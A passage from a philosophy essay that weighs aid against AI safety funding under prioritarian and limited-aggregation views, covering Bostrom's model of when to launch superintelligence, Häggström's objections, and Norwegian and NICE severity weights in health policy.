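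Work on AI accounts for up to 10 billion of the roughly 320 billion dollars they itemise in the package. They do not say how much of the fall in risk it would produce. On their cautious values, spending 10 billion dollars on AI work would be justified if it lowered the risk by only about 1.5 in 100,000.

Jones (2025) makes a similar argument about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of national income a year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of Jones's economic model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even without counting future generations.

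Both arguments compare AI risk reduction with what Americans are willing to pay for their own safety, which is a much easier test to pass than a comparison with aid. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell to put the cost of saving a life with nets at about 4,000 dollars. If everyone in the world is counted, Shulman and Thornley's package would save about five million lives in expectation, at up to 80,000 dollars each, or 16,000 with their preferred estimate. But if the 10 billion dollars for AI produced half of the 0.1-point reduction, it would save 2.5 million lives at 4,000 dollars each, about the same as nets. The AI work could plausibly be much better value than the whole package, but the chapter doesn't establish by how much.

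### Whose willingness to pay

A value of life based on willingness to pay rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. Shulman and Thornley mention that the Environmental Protection Agency adjusts its figure for growth in real incomes. US agencies apply one average figure to rich and poor alike, but basing values on willingness to pay gives very different figures for people in different countries.

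If someone on the international poverty line would give up a year's income, about 1,095 international dollars, to avoid a 1% risk of death, her life would be valued at about 110,000 dollars, roughly one sixty-fourth of the lowest American figure. She could probably afford even less, since she needs most of her income for food. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of global catastrophe would save about 450,000 extremely poor people in expectation, two and a half times the number of Americans it would save. Yet the calculation would value the poor people's lives at about 50 billion dollars and the Americans' at 1.27 trillion, which a prioritarian will find backwards.

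Using such values is defensible when the people who benefit also pay. A government that forced poor citizens to buy as much safety as rich people want would leave them less money for food and school fees. Shulman and Thornley want democratic governments to adopt policies that their own citizens would accept, and they point out that cost-benefit analysis rarely requires people to pay much more than is in their interests. But this defence doesn't apply to a donor, because the poor are not paying, and how much they could afford is weak evidence of how much their lives matter.

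Giving every life the same value would greatly increase the benefit of lowering a global risk, since most of the people protected live outside rich countries. It would increase the value of aid by a larger factor, because all of the recipients are poor. The choice would then depend on how many lives, or years of life, each option saves per dollar. Giving extra weight to people with low incomes would favour aid further, by an amount that depends on how much worse off they are.

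Aid does well even if poor people's lives are valued less than rich people's. If a poor person's life counted for only 50,000 dollars, saving it with bed nets would still produce benefits worth more than twelve times the cost. The whole catastrophe package returns about 1.6 times its cost on cautious assumptions and over twenty times on generous ones. Aid would often pass the kind of cost-benefit test that Shulman and Thornley use if governments counted benefits to foreigners. The two think there is a case for counting them, and also argue that governments should count what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments, including any to people in other countries.

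### How high the risk would have to be

Rethink Priorities concedes that, even under contractualism, work on AI "clearly beats" work on global poverty if the risk of extinction is high enough and a donor can reduce it by enough. This fits the case of the two children, where only the change in probability matters. A high risk matters because it leaves room for a large reduction. If the risk were only one in a million, as in Ord's estimate for an asteroid, even eliminating it would do far less for a poor child than a bed net would.

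They add that the catastrophe has to be likely enough to affect people already alive, and that many estimates of the danger over the next few decades are quite low. They doubt that most people hold views about AI which imply that the research is a better choice than aid. That is a judgement about what people believe, though, and a donor with good reason to think the risk is high need not share it.

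Estimates of the risk are a weak basis for settling the matter. Shulman and Thornley put existential risk from AI close to Ord's estimate of 10% over the next century. They also cite Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% by 2070, and a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was 5% for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. These figures date from 2020 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to what experts think in 2026. Even less is known about how far money lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The biological risk model that Thorstad examines simply assumes that 250 billion dollars would reduce the danger by 1% of its current level.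 Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have little objective guidance for their figures, while the evidence on bed nets is relatively hard, and they call for more research. They still think it unreasonable to be so pessimistic that nets come out ahead, but they reach that judgement by counting at least a hundred trillion future people.

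## Bostrom's case that priority to the worse off favours faster AI

An AI system powerful enough to kill everyone might also be able to cure most diseases and slow ageing, and people who are poor, sick or old could gain a great deal from that. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher best known for his work on the danger of human extinction, asks when people alive today should want *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to arrive. He argues that an early launch is often in people's interests even if it might well kill them, and that giving priority to the worse off makes the best date earlier still.

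### Why a high risk could be worth taking

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The operation might kill her, but without it she will soon die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

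(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%.

Waiting may be better than either option, because safety research can lower the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the speed at which research lowers the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. The best wait is short if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also if progress is very slow, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

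The table adds Bostrom's further assumptions one at a time. The threshold in the second column follows from his assumptions if safety never improves. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and apply to a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumption added | Risk below which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
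|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference to the threshold. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. The last row accounts for the fact that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Even in that row, someone who starts from a 50% risk and waits the optimal 8.4 years would launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

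Later versions of Bostrom's model treat the time spent building the system separately from any pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so the best plan in these versions is often to build it quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely.

### Why the worse off have less reason to wait

These results are averages, and Bostrom points out that people's interests differ. Old and sick people may die before a cautious launch, while young and healthy people can wait for better odds. People whose lives are going badly can also rationally accept a higher risk of death for a chance at a much better life, since they would lose less if the launch failed and gain more if it succeeded. Other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should therefore prefer an earlier date than comfortable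 and secure people. If a social planner gives their interests extra weight, the best date for the world moves earlier.

Bostrom thinks that people in poor countries can expect to die sooner on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger and so might seem to have more time to wait. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. He grants that the gap is much smaller when he compares the average number of years that people now living have left, but he says that the poor still have fewer. He also accepts that the gap may narrow within their lifetimes.

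An average can hide large differences among the poor. The table applies Bostrom's formula to the three imagined people, again with a risk that falls by 10% a year. The table is only an illustration, because it considers just how long each person has left to live and treats their yearly risk of death as constant.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
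|---|---|---|---|
| Poor child | 63 | 4.5 years | 13.2 years |
| Poor adult | 35 | None | 8.3 years |
| Rich adult | 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years |

Bostrom is right that the poor adult should want AI slightly sooner than the rich adult, but the poor child should want to wait longest. Whether priority to the worse off favours speed therefore depends partly on which poor people count as worst off, and that depends on how lifespan is counted. Bostrom considers four ways of counting it, and one, which he rejects, would make the best date for AI significantly later.

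People also care about each other, so a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. But if the old count as worse off, giving their wishes extra weight slightly favours delay, because the people they care about are mostly younger.

### What the argument means for a donor

In the choice between aid and AI safety, extra weight for the poor either favours aid or cancels out. Bostrom uses it to argue for accepting more risk from AI. His argument counts against long delays but not against safety research as such. Research that makes an AI launch safer without delaying it becomes far more valuable if success would bring very long lives.

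When surviving the launch meant living to 65 in poverty, a cut in AI risk had to be 2.86 percentage points to be worth as much to the poor adult as the cash transfer. If surviving meant 1,400 excellent years, a cut of about 0.036 percentage points would be enough (0.5 ÷ 1,400). Bed nets would also become more valuable, because a child who survives malaria might live to share the same gains.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and he lists many ways that trying to delay it could backfire. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. The analysis also leaves out future generations. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people as the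 correct view all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible one.

### Whether the gains would reach the poor

In Bostrom's model, everyone gets the same long life if the launch succeeds. He mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope. That possibility matters a great deal to the distributional argument, because an AI catastrophe would certainly reach the poor, while the benefits might not.

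His own remarks about medicine give some grounds for doubt. He notes that new treatments often need long trials and then more time to reach people worldwide. He also wrote that longevity treatments developed without superintelligence would find it hard to have a global effect if they were expensive. Superintelligence might make treatments cheap, but poor people's access would still depend on who controlled it. One reader objected that its owners might use it to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse for the powerless than death.

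Suppose the poor adult has only some chance of sharing in the gains from a successful launch, and otherwise lives out his life as before. The table shows the highest risk of death he should accept for a launch now rather than never, with no discounting. The second row replaces 1,400 excellent years with 60, about what better medicine might offer if it didn't stop ageing.

| Gain from a successful launch | Certain to reach him | 10% chance | 1% chance |
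|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 excellent years | 99% | 89% | 44% |
| 60 excellent years | 71% | 20% | 2% |

A rich adult who is certain to get the same gains should accept a risk of up to 97% for the 1,400-year life and 40% for the shorter one. Bostrom's point is that the poor adult should accept more risk than this if he is also certain to get them. But he should accept less risk than the rich adult if his chance of access is only 10%, and for the 1,400-year life this is true of any chance below about 48%. If the poor are less than half as likely as the rich to benefit, they may have more reason to be cautious, even though they have less to lose.

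The table also shows how much the acceptable risk depends on very long lives. A gain of 1,400 years is so large that even a 1% chance of it would justify a 44% risk of death. Readers who find that absurd have reason to doubt that a person's interests grow in proportion to the length of her life, or that such a life is probable enough to base a policy on. In Bostrom's own simple model, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33% if success adds only twenty years to the average forty.

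### Whether aid could deliver some of the gains

The poor adult has little to lose partly because nobody has relieved his poverty. If aid gave him the rich adult's quality of life and lifespan, he would have fifty years left at a quality of 0.9, worth 45 quality-adjusted years instead of 17.5. If successful AI would give him 1,400 years, the highest risk he should accept then falls only from 99% to 97%. If it would give him 60 excellent years, that risk falls from 71% to 25%.

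So if superintelligence would bring only moderate improvements, aid could provide much of what makes the gamble attractive to the poor, without any risk of extinction. No existing aid programme does nearly as much as this example supposes. Still, there is something troubling about treating people's poverty as a reason to expose them to danger when others could afford to reduce that poverty. An employer may be right that desperate people would accept dangerous work, but relieving their desperation is often the better response.

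Aid cannot give anyone a thousand years of life, and medical research without superintelligence might take a long time to slow ageing. Bostrom accepts that if such research succeeded, the best date to launch superintelligence could be much later. In his example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years to launch would be less dangerous for them than waiting ten years is now. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it is the main alternative to superintelligence for saving people now alive.

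### What the Priority View says about the gamble

Bostrom describes priority as giving extra weight to benefits for people who would otherwise be badly off, which fits ex ante prioritarianism. Ex post prioritarianism treats the gamble differently, because it gives little weight to the later centuries of a very long life and much more to an early death.

With a logarithm, launching now would be better for the poor child than never launching only if the risk were below about 52%, compared with 98% on expected well-being alone. The figure falls from 99% to 83% for the poor adult and from 97% to 81% for the rich adult. Priority therefore makes the gamble less attractive for all three, especially the child, though the poor adult should still accept slightly more risk than the rich one. These illustrative figures assume that everyone would live a full lifespan without superintelligence. But ex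 post prioritarians would also give extra weight to the children who die of malaria and other causes while developers wait, which favours launching sooner.

Bostrom's claim that giving priority to the worse off shortens the optimal wait for AI is therefore less general than it seems. It is plausible for poor adults with access to AI's benefits, if priority depends on people's prospects. For young children, an ex post view, on which priority depends on how lives actually turn out, may favour more caution than maximising life expectancy would.

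### Consent and what people want

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds of success. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent, an omission he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

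When another reader raised a similar worry about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that one can analyse what a choice would mean for people without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result. A majority vote would not fully answer the worry either, since in medicine other patients cannot outvote the person facing surgery. But delay also harms people who never agreed to it, so to require consent only for launching is to assume that imposing a new danger is worse than leaving an old one in place. Many people believe this, and Bostrom's model leaves it out.

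Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people want. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey to support this. Bostrom notes that what people say may differ from their narrow interests, for instance because they care about future generations or have different beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

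General attitudes to AI are weak evidence on this point. Someone in a poor country may welcome AI in a clinic or on a phone without being willing to risk extinction for a longer life. People in poor and rich countries may also give different answers because they expect different things from AI, even if they would accept the same risk.

Häggström's broadest charge is that Bostrom protects himself by saying he is only working out what follows from considering the interests of existing people, while readers will conclude that the world should hurry. He calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The charge is partly fair, since phrases like "swift to harbor" are easy to quote without their conditions, but it doesn't show that the modest claim is wrong.

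Even a little concern for future people changes the results a lot. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. In this case, existing people would lose fairly little by waiting much longer than the supposed best date, since their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008.

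### Killing most people to benefit a few

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the remaining 3%. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is worse, because in the second the survivors can have descendants. The objector adds that the later models face the same problem at lower risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 32%.

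Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy. It doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it ignores how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that egalitarians would object to the extremely unequal outcomes of a lottery.

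The first of these moral distinctions doesn't help much, because people who knowingly launch a system with a high chance of killing everyone are doing more than allowing progress. The point about inequality is stronger, but prioritarians cannot use it, since both versions of the Priority View treat equal risks alike whether people die together or separately.

On the Competing Claims View, there is a basis for distinguishing the lottery from the launch. In the lottery, some people live for centuries because others die. In a shared catastrophe nobody gains from anyone else's death, so it is easier to justify the gamble to each person as being for her own sake. That justification works only if she would share in the benefits. If the poor would die in a catastrophe but gain little from success, they would be bearing a risk for people who are already better off, as Albert does when he risks his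 sight so that Bob may gain.

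## Urgency as present deprivation or as the size of the loss

In Bostrom's argument, the poor adult can accept more risk from AI than the rich adult because he has less to lose. What this implies about whom a donor should help depends on what makes a claim urgent. The poor adult's claim is more urgent if urgency depends on how badly the claimant's life is going. But if it depends on how much the claimant would lose, the rich adult has the more urgent claim to protection from death, since she has 36 to lose and he has 17.5.

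Both ideas of urgency are familiar. A farmer who has been hungry for years and a lawyer whose appendix burst this morning both seem to need help urgently, although the lawyer's life was going well until today.

### Two people measured against a full life

The table shows how far each person falls short of a full life, set at the rich adult's full lifetime total of 72. The figures are again stipulated, and the results are only illustrations.

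| Person and outcome | Lifetime total | Shortfall from 72 | What help could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor adult, lives to 65 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 0.5 (cash transfer) |
| Rich adult, dies now | 36 | 36 | 36 (rescue) |
| Poor adult, dies now | 15 | 57 | 17.5 (rescue) |
| Poor child, dies now | 1 | 71 | 31.5 (rescue) |

Even if no catastrophe comes, the poor adult suffers greater deprivation over his lifetime than the rich adult does if she dies at forty. But help can change far more for her.

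Suppose a donor can either give him the transfer, which would remove about 1% of his shortfall, or save her from certain death, which would remove all of hers. A donor who always helped whoever would otherwise have the lower lifetime total would give him the transfer and let her die. Under the Atkinson formula, that choice requires a γ above about 16, more than five times the highest value used earlier. Hardly anyone would accept priority that strong, so deprivation can at most increase the weight of a gain, and the urgency of a claim also depends on the gain's size.

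Many transfers could still outweigh one rescue. Seventy-two of them would add as much well-being as saving her, or about 45 with a logarithmic function. Someone who limits aggregation would first ask whether the poor adult could permissibly keep the transfer rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. He probably could, since he has so little and the transfer would improve his life for ten years.

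Donations to AI safety research, however, can reduce a risk of death but not prevent a certain one. If the research lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, the rich adult's expected gain is 0.0036, and the transfer is worth about 140 times as much to the poor adult. Ranking claims by expected gain then also favours the poor adult. The dispute about urgency matters more to someone who judges how serious a threat is before discounting it for probability.

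It also matters whether danger itself makes a person badly off. Privitera (2017) points out in a note to *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that the people in Voorhoeve's examples already have an illness that lowers their well-being, so Voorhoeve's definition of a strong claim needs adjusting when the harm is still to come. If baseline well-being means a person's expected lifetime total without help, certain death lowers the rich adult's baseline from 72 to 36, while a 10% risk of death lowers it only to 68.4. The same 10% risk would lower the poor adult's baseline from 32.5 to 30.75, so a danger they share never makes the rich adult the worse off of the two.

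### Scanlon on preference and urgency

Comparing people's claims requires a standard for measuring what each person would gain or lose. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that we misjudge urgency if we use a subjective standard. In his example, which Nagel quotes in *The Justification of Equality*, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He wants the monument more than the food, but his claim to other people's help with it is weaker than a claim to help getting enough to eat, even if both require the same amount of help.

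Staying alive would rank high on almost any objective standard, so a rich person facing death has an urgent claim. Her wealth neither weakens nor strengthens that claim, whereas it would count in her favour if we measured urgency by how much she would pay to survive. An objective standard might also exclude part of the 36 units she stands to lose. Each of her years counts for 0.9 because her life is going well, and some of that value may come from comforts that strangers have little reason to provide. If every year of life counted equally, she would lose 40 units by dying now and the poor adult would lose 35, which are much closer than 36 and 17.5.

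Scanlon's distinction does not rank hunger against death, since both threaten interests that are important by an objective standard. He also thought the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. For instance, if we say food is more urgent than monuments because others have more reason to provide it, we have only restated the judgement we wanted to explain. This uncertainty matters more for cash, which recipients spend as they choose, than for the choice between bednets and AI safety research, since both protect people's survival.

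### Nagel on the most urgent needs

Nagel's 1977 lecture covers much of the same material as his essay "Equality", including a family's choice between the city and the suburb. He describes egalitarianism as ranking people's needs by urgency and meeting the most urgent first, however many people have less urgent ones. Adding another healthy child who would prefer the suburb does not make it less urgent to help the child with the handicap. The interests that count are features of a person's life as a whole, such as health, nourishment, freedom and self-respect, rather than momentary desires.

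To compare two people, Nagel would consider the choice from each person's point of view and pick the option that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. The rich adult would have to accept her own death, while the poor adult would have to accept missing a modest improvement, so by this test the rich adult's claim is clearly more urgent. But Nagel also gives priority to the people with the worst overall life prospects. That seems to favour the poor adult, whose lifetime total is lower even if the rich adult dies.

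Nagel partly resolves this himself. He finds it implausible to rank any improvement for a worse-off person above any improvement for a better-off one, though that would be the simplest rule. He would treat a large improvement somewhat higher up the scale as more urgent than a very small one lower down, which is enough to justify saving the rich adult. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, notes that some of Nagel's passages conflict with this position and others support it. Voorhoeve himself holds that neither the size of the gain nor the level it starts from always takes precedence.

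Nagel doubts that urgency can always override the number of people affected. If the choice is between preventing severe hardship for some very poor people and preventing substantial hardship for a much larger group who are still struggling to subsist, he finds it very difficult to believe that the size of the larger group is irrelevant. This matters for a shared risk because many of the people who would benefit from lowering it live just above the extreme poverty line. But his example involves hardship that is certain to occur, so it doesn't show that tiny reductions in risk for many people add up in the same way.

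### Having enough

On a threshold view, priority to the worse off stops once people have enough. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters whether each person has enough, not whether some have less than others. In one example, ten people each need five units of a medicine or food to survive, and only forty units are available. If the units were shared equally, everyone would get four and die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

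Frankfurt was mainly discussing money, and a rich person has no claim to more of that. But in his example, someone without the medicine she needs to survive does not have enough, whatever else she owns. So the threat of death could put a rich person below the threshold for health while she is far above the one for income. His example also implies that, if what matters is reaching the threshold, a small transfer that raises the poor adult's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.55 may achieve little, because he is still poor. Most people would reject that conclusion, since ten years of better meals are valuable to him even if he stays poor.

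Roger Crisp, who later defended the Priority View against Otsuka and Voorhoeve, proposed a different threshold in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). He saw no reason to favor the rich over the super-rich when handing out fine wine. In his view, priority applies only to people badly off enough to deserve compassion, and non-trivial benefits to them come before any benefits to people above the threshold. Among people below it, a benefit matters more the larger it is and the worse off its recipient is. Crisp tentatively suggested that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone.

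With a threshold that high, the rich adult would fall well short if she died at forty, so she would deserve compassion. The poor adult would also be below it, and the donor would compare their gains much as a prioritarian does. If a lifetime total of 35 is enough, however, the rich adult has already passed the threshold with 36, while the poor adult will never reach it. Half a unit for him then takes absolute priority over her remaining forty years.

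This makes it hard to place the threshold. A low threshold gives the extremely poor strong priority but implies that a death at forty is no cause for compassion. A high one avoids that result, but most people in the world are below it, so it does little to favour the extremely poor in particular.

When the AI risk is small, the rich adult's expected total is still close to 72. If the threshold is somewhat lower and applies to people's prospects, she has enough, and her claim to a lower risk gets no priority. Extremely poor people's claims to the same reduction get priority because they are below the threshold with or without a catastrophe.

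### Severity in Norwegian and English health policy

Severity has been a criterion for setting priorities in Norwegian health care since 1987, but it long lacked a precise definition. The Norwegian government's *Severity of illness and priority setting in Norway* (2015) summarises the work of a group that surveyed clinicians, decision-makers and patient organisations and found no common understanding of the term. The group proposed a definition in words, mainly for doctors treating individual patients, and a numerical one for decisions about new medicines and public health programmes. The definition in words includes pain, present loss of function and future loss of healthy years, so it covers both deprivation and loss, while the numerical one counts only future loss.

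The group considered several numerical measures of severity. *Prognosis* is the number of healthy years a patient has left. The group thought this might be closest to the intuitive idea of severity, but having three years left is a much greater loss at thirty than at seventy. *Absolute shortfall* is the number of future healthy years a condition takes away, through early death or lower quality of life, and *proportional shortfall* is the share it takes away. The group preferred absolute shortfall because it judged losing 20 of 40 remaining healthy years more serious than losing one of two. It rejected adding healthy years lost earlier in life because it thought health services should treat disease, not compensate for past ill health.

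Under the group's proposal, Norway would pay up to 275,000 kroner for each healthy year gained for patients with an absolute shortfall of less than four years, and up to 825,000 for those with a shortfall of more than twenty. A healthy year for the most severely ill can therefore count three times as much as one for the least severely ill. The limit does not keep rising for shortfalls beyond twenty years.

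Norwegian officials still use these amounts as a guide. Prices and wages in the health service have risen about 40% since 2016, and in 2026 several members of parliament proposed raising the amounts to match. The Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services' *Dokument 8:238 S (2025-2026)* (2026) explains that the minister disagreed because nobody has good data on how much more health the service now produces for its money. Stortinget's *Innst. 416 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a parliamentary committee report, includes a majority proposal for a new estimate by autumn 2028. This argument is about what a healthy year costs to produce, whereas the ministry says the extra weight for severity rests on ethical judgements.

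In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new treatments are worth their cost to the public health service. In 2022 it replaced its extra weight for life-extending treatments near the end of life with a *severity modifier*. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024, updated September 2026) gives the rule in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or a longer time in worse health.

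| Weight on each QALY gained | Share of future QALYs lost | Number of future QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight, and ignores past health. In Wailoo's example, patients aged 20 would live to 80 in full health without their condition, but with it they can expect to live to 70 at half that quality. They lose 35 of 60 QALYs, or 58%. The example leaves out discounting, but in actual decisions NICE discounts future years at 3.5% a year.

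The two countries treat the threat of death differently. A man who has two healthy years left and will die today without treatment gets the highest weight under NICE's rule, because he would lose all of his remaining healthy years, but Norway's rule puts him in the least severe group, because he would lose only two. Both rules give high priority to a young patient facing death, since she would lose many years and all that she has left.

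Neither agency applies its rule to poverty, but applying the rules this way illustrates what they measure. The next table treats the poor adult's lower quality of life and shorter lifespan as if an illness caused them, and uses a life to 80 at a quality of 0.9 as the benchmark.

| Measure | Poor adult, not facing death | Rich adult, facing death now |
|---|---|---|
| Future loss, undiscounted | 27.5 | 36 |
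| Future loss, discounted | About 11 | About 19 |
| Share of future lost, discounted | 53% | 100% |
| Severity group in Norway | Highest | Highest |
| NICE weight | 1 | 1.7 |

Norway's rule would treat both as severely ill, so the choice between the rescue and the transfer would depend on the size of the gain. NICE's rule would give extra weight only to the rich adult. Much of the poor adult's future loss comes after age 65, where discounting shrinks it. Neither rule counts the remaining 12 units of his lifetime shortfall, which are in the past. Leaving them out is enough to make the rich adult the worse off.

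Norway also has a rule for prevention, which is closer to a donor's choice. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Submission guidelines For Single Technology Assessment of Medicinal Products* (2018), updated in July 2026, base severity on the people who would get the disease, from the age at which it typically begins. By the same reasoning, the severity of malaria would depend on the losses of the children who catch it, not on the small average loss across every child with a net. A fatal AI catastrophe would also count as highly severe, because the average victim would lose far more than twenty years. But a high severity weight does not make prevention more likely to work, so the expected gain from AI safety research could still be very small.

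Neither set of weights came from a theory of how much priority the worse off deserve. Norway's group based its upper limit partly on established practice. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Gorrod and Dunning, 2026) reports that NICE intended its modifier to be cost-neutral. NICE found that the average weight had stayed very close to the average under the old rule. The figure of 1.7 is therefore weak evidence of how much more a gain to a severely ill person matters.

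Two recent changes left the multipliers unchanged. In April 2026, NICE (2026) raised the standard cost it will accept to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, or £42,500 to £59,500 at the highest weight. In August it adopted new values for the questionnaire it uses to score quality of life. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, the new values are unlikely to change the severity weight in most appraisals.

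### What surveys of moral judgement can show

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list. The two questions were whether preventing enough cases of paraplegia in other people could justify letting one young adult die, and whether preventing enough mild, day-long headaches could.

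| Answer about paraplegia | Enough headaches would outweigh the death | No number of headaches would |
|---|---|---|
| Enough cases would outweigh the death | 4.1% | 63.9% |
| No number of cases would | 0.8% | 31.2% |

Most respondents gave the answers that limited aggregation implies. Only 4.1% gave the answers that follow from utilitarianism and the standard form of the Priority View, which both imply that enough headaches would outweigh a death. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably isn't representative even of philosophers, because people interested in aggregation were more likely to take part.

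The survey doesn't test the comparison between aid and AI risk, because all the benefits in it are certain and neither question mentions poverty. Someone who would never let a person die to prevent headaches might still think that many small reductions in the risk of death could outweigh one life. The answers don't show whether people see a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying as more like a headache or more like paraplegia.

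People's answers can also change as they learn more. When NICE held a public dialogue about severe disease, very few participants knew at first that paying for a new treatment takes money from other care. Once they understood this, many took a more nuanced view of when it is acceptable to give severe conditions extra weight. A survey that describes only the patients who would benefit may therefore miss what people would think after considering everyone affected.

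Even well-informed agreement does not prove a moral claim. Voorhoeve looks for principles that explain people's confident judgements and also fit with other attractive principles and deeper ideals. The philosopher John Halstead objects that one can always adjust a theory to match such judgements, and that doing so is ad hoc without an independent reason. A survey cannot supply that reason or rule out a shared mistake, such as failing to grasp how much suffering a billion headaches would involve, but it can show that a judgement is common enough to need explaining.

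A public agency has a further reason to consult citizens, because it spends their money and should be able to justify its decisions to them. That reason is weaker for a private donor choosing between aid and AI safety. Most of the people whose claims she compares live outside Norway and England, and surveys of European philosophers and patients will include few if any people who have lived in extreme poverty.

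## Whole lives or present condition

The severity rules in Norway and England do not count a patient's past health. Whether a donor should also ignore the past depends on the period over which we judge who is worse off. A *whole-life measure* covers a person's well-being from birth to death, while a *time-slice measure* covers her well-being at a particular time, such as this year. A retired teacher who lived comfortably for seventy years and is now in severe pain is well off on a whole-life measure but badly off on a time-slice one.

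The World Bank's poverty line works like a time-slice measure because it concerns what a household consumes now. Philosophers who defend priority to the worse off more often consider whole lives. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Adler and Holtug 2025) defines prioritarianism in terms of lifetime well-being, and Nagel wrote that egalitarians should compare people by "the prospective quality of their lives as a whole, from birth to death".

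### Compensation within a life

The main reason for comparing whole lives is that a later benefit can make up for an earlier hardship if the same person gets both. A medical student who lives cheaply for years is not treated unfairly, because she will enjoy a doctor's income herself. We would not say the same of someone who stayed poor so that another person could become a doctor.

Adler considers a case in which Mia and Jude each live for two periods, and compares the first two arrangements in the table. The third arrangement extends the case.

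| Arrangement | Mia's two periods | Jude's two periods | Lifetime totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranks | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 20 and 40 |
| Taking turns | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 30 and 30 |
| Equal throughout | 15, 15 | 15, 15 | 30 and 30 |

Anyone who gives priority to people with worse lives will prefer taking turns to fixed ranks. The two are equally good on a time-slice measure, because each contains two periods at 10 and two at 20. This is a serious defect in the measure, since it implies that a society with a permanent underclass is no worse than one where everybody spends some time at the bottom.

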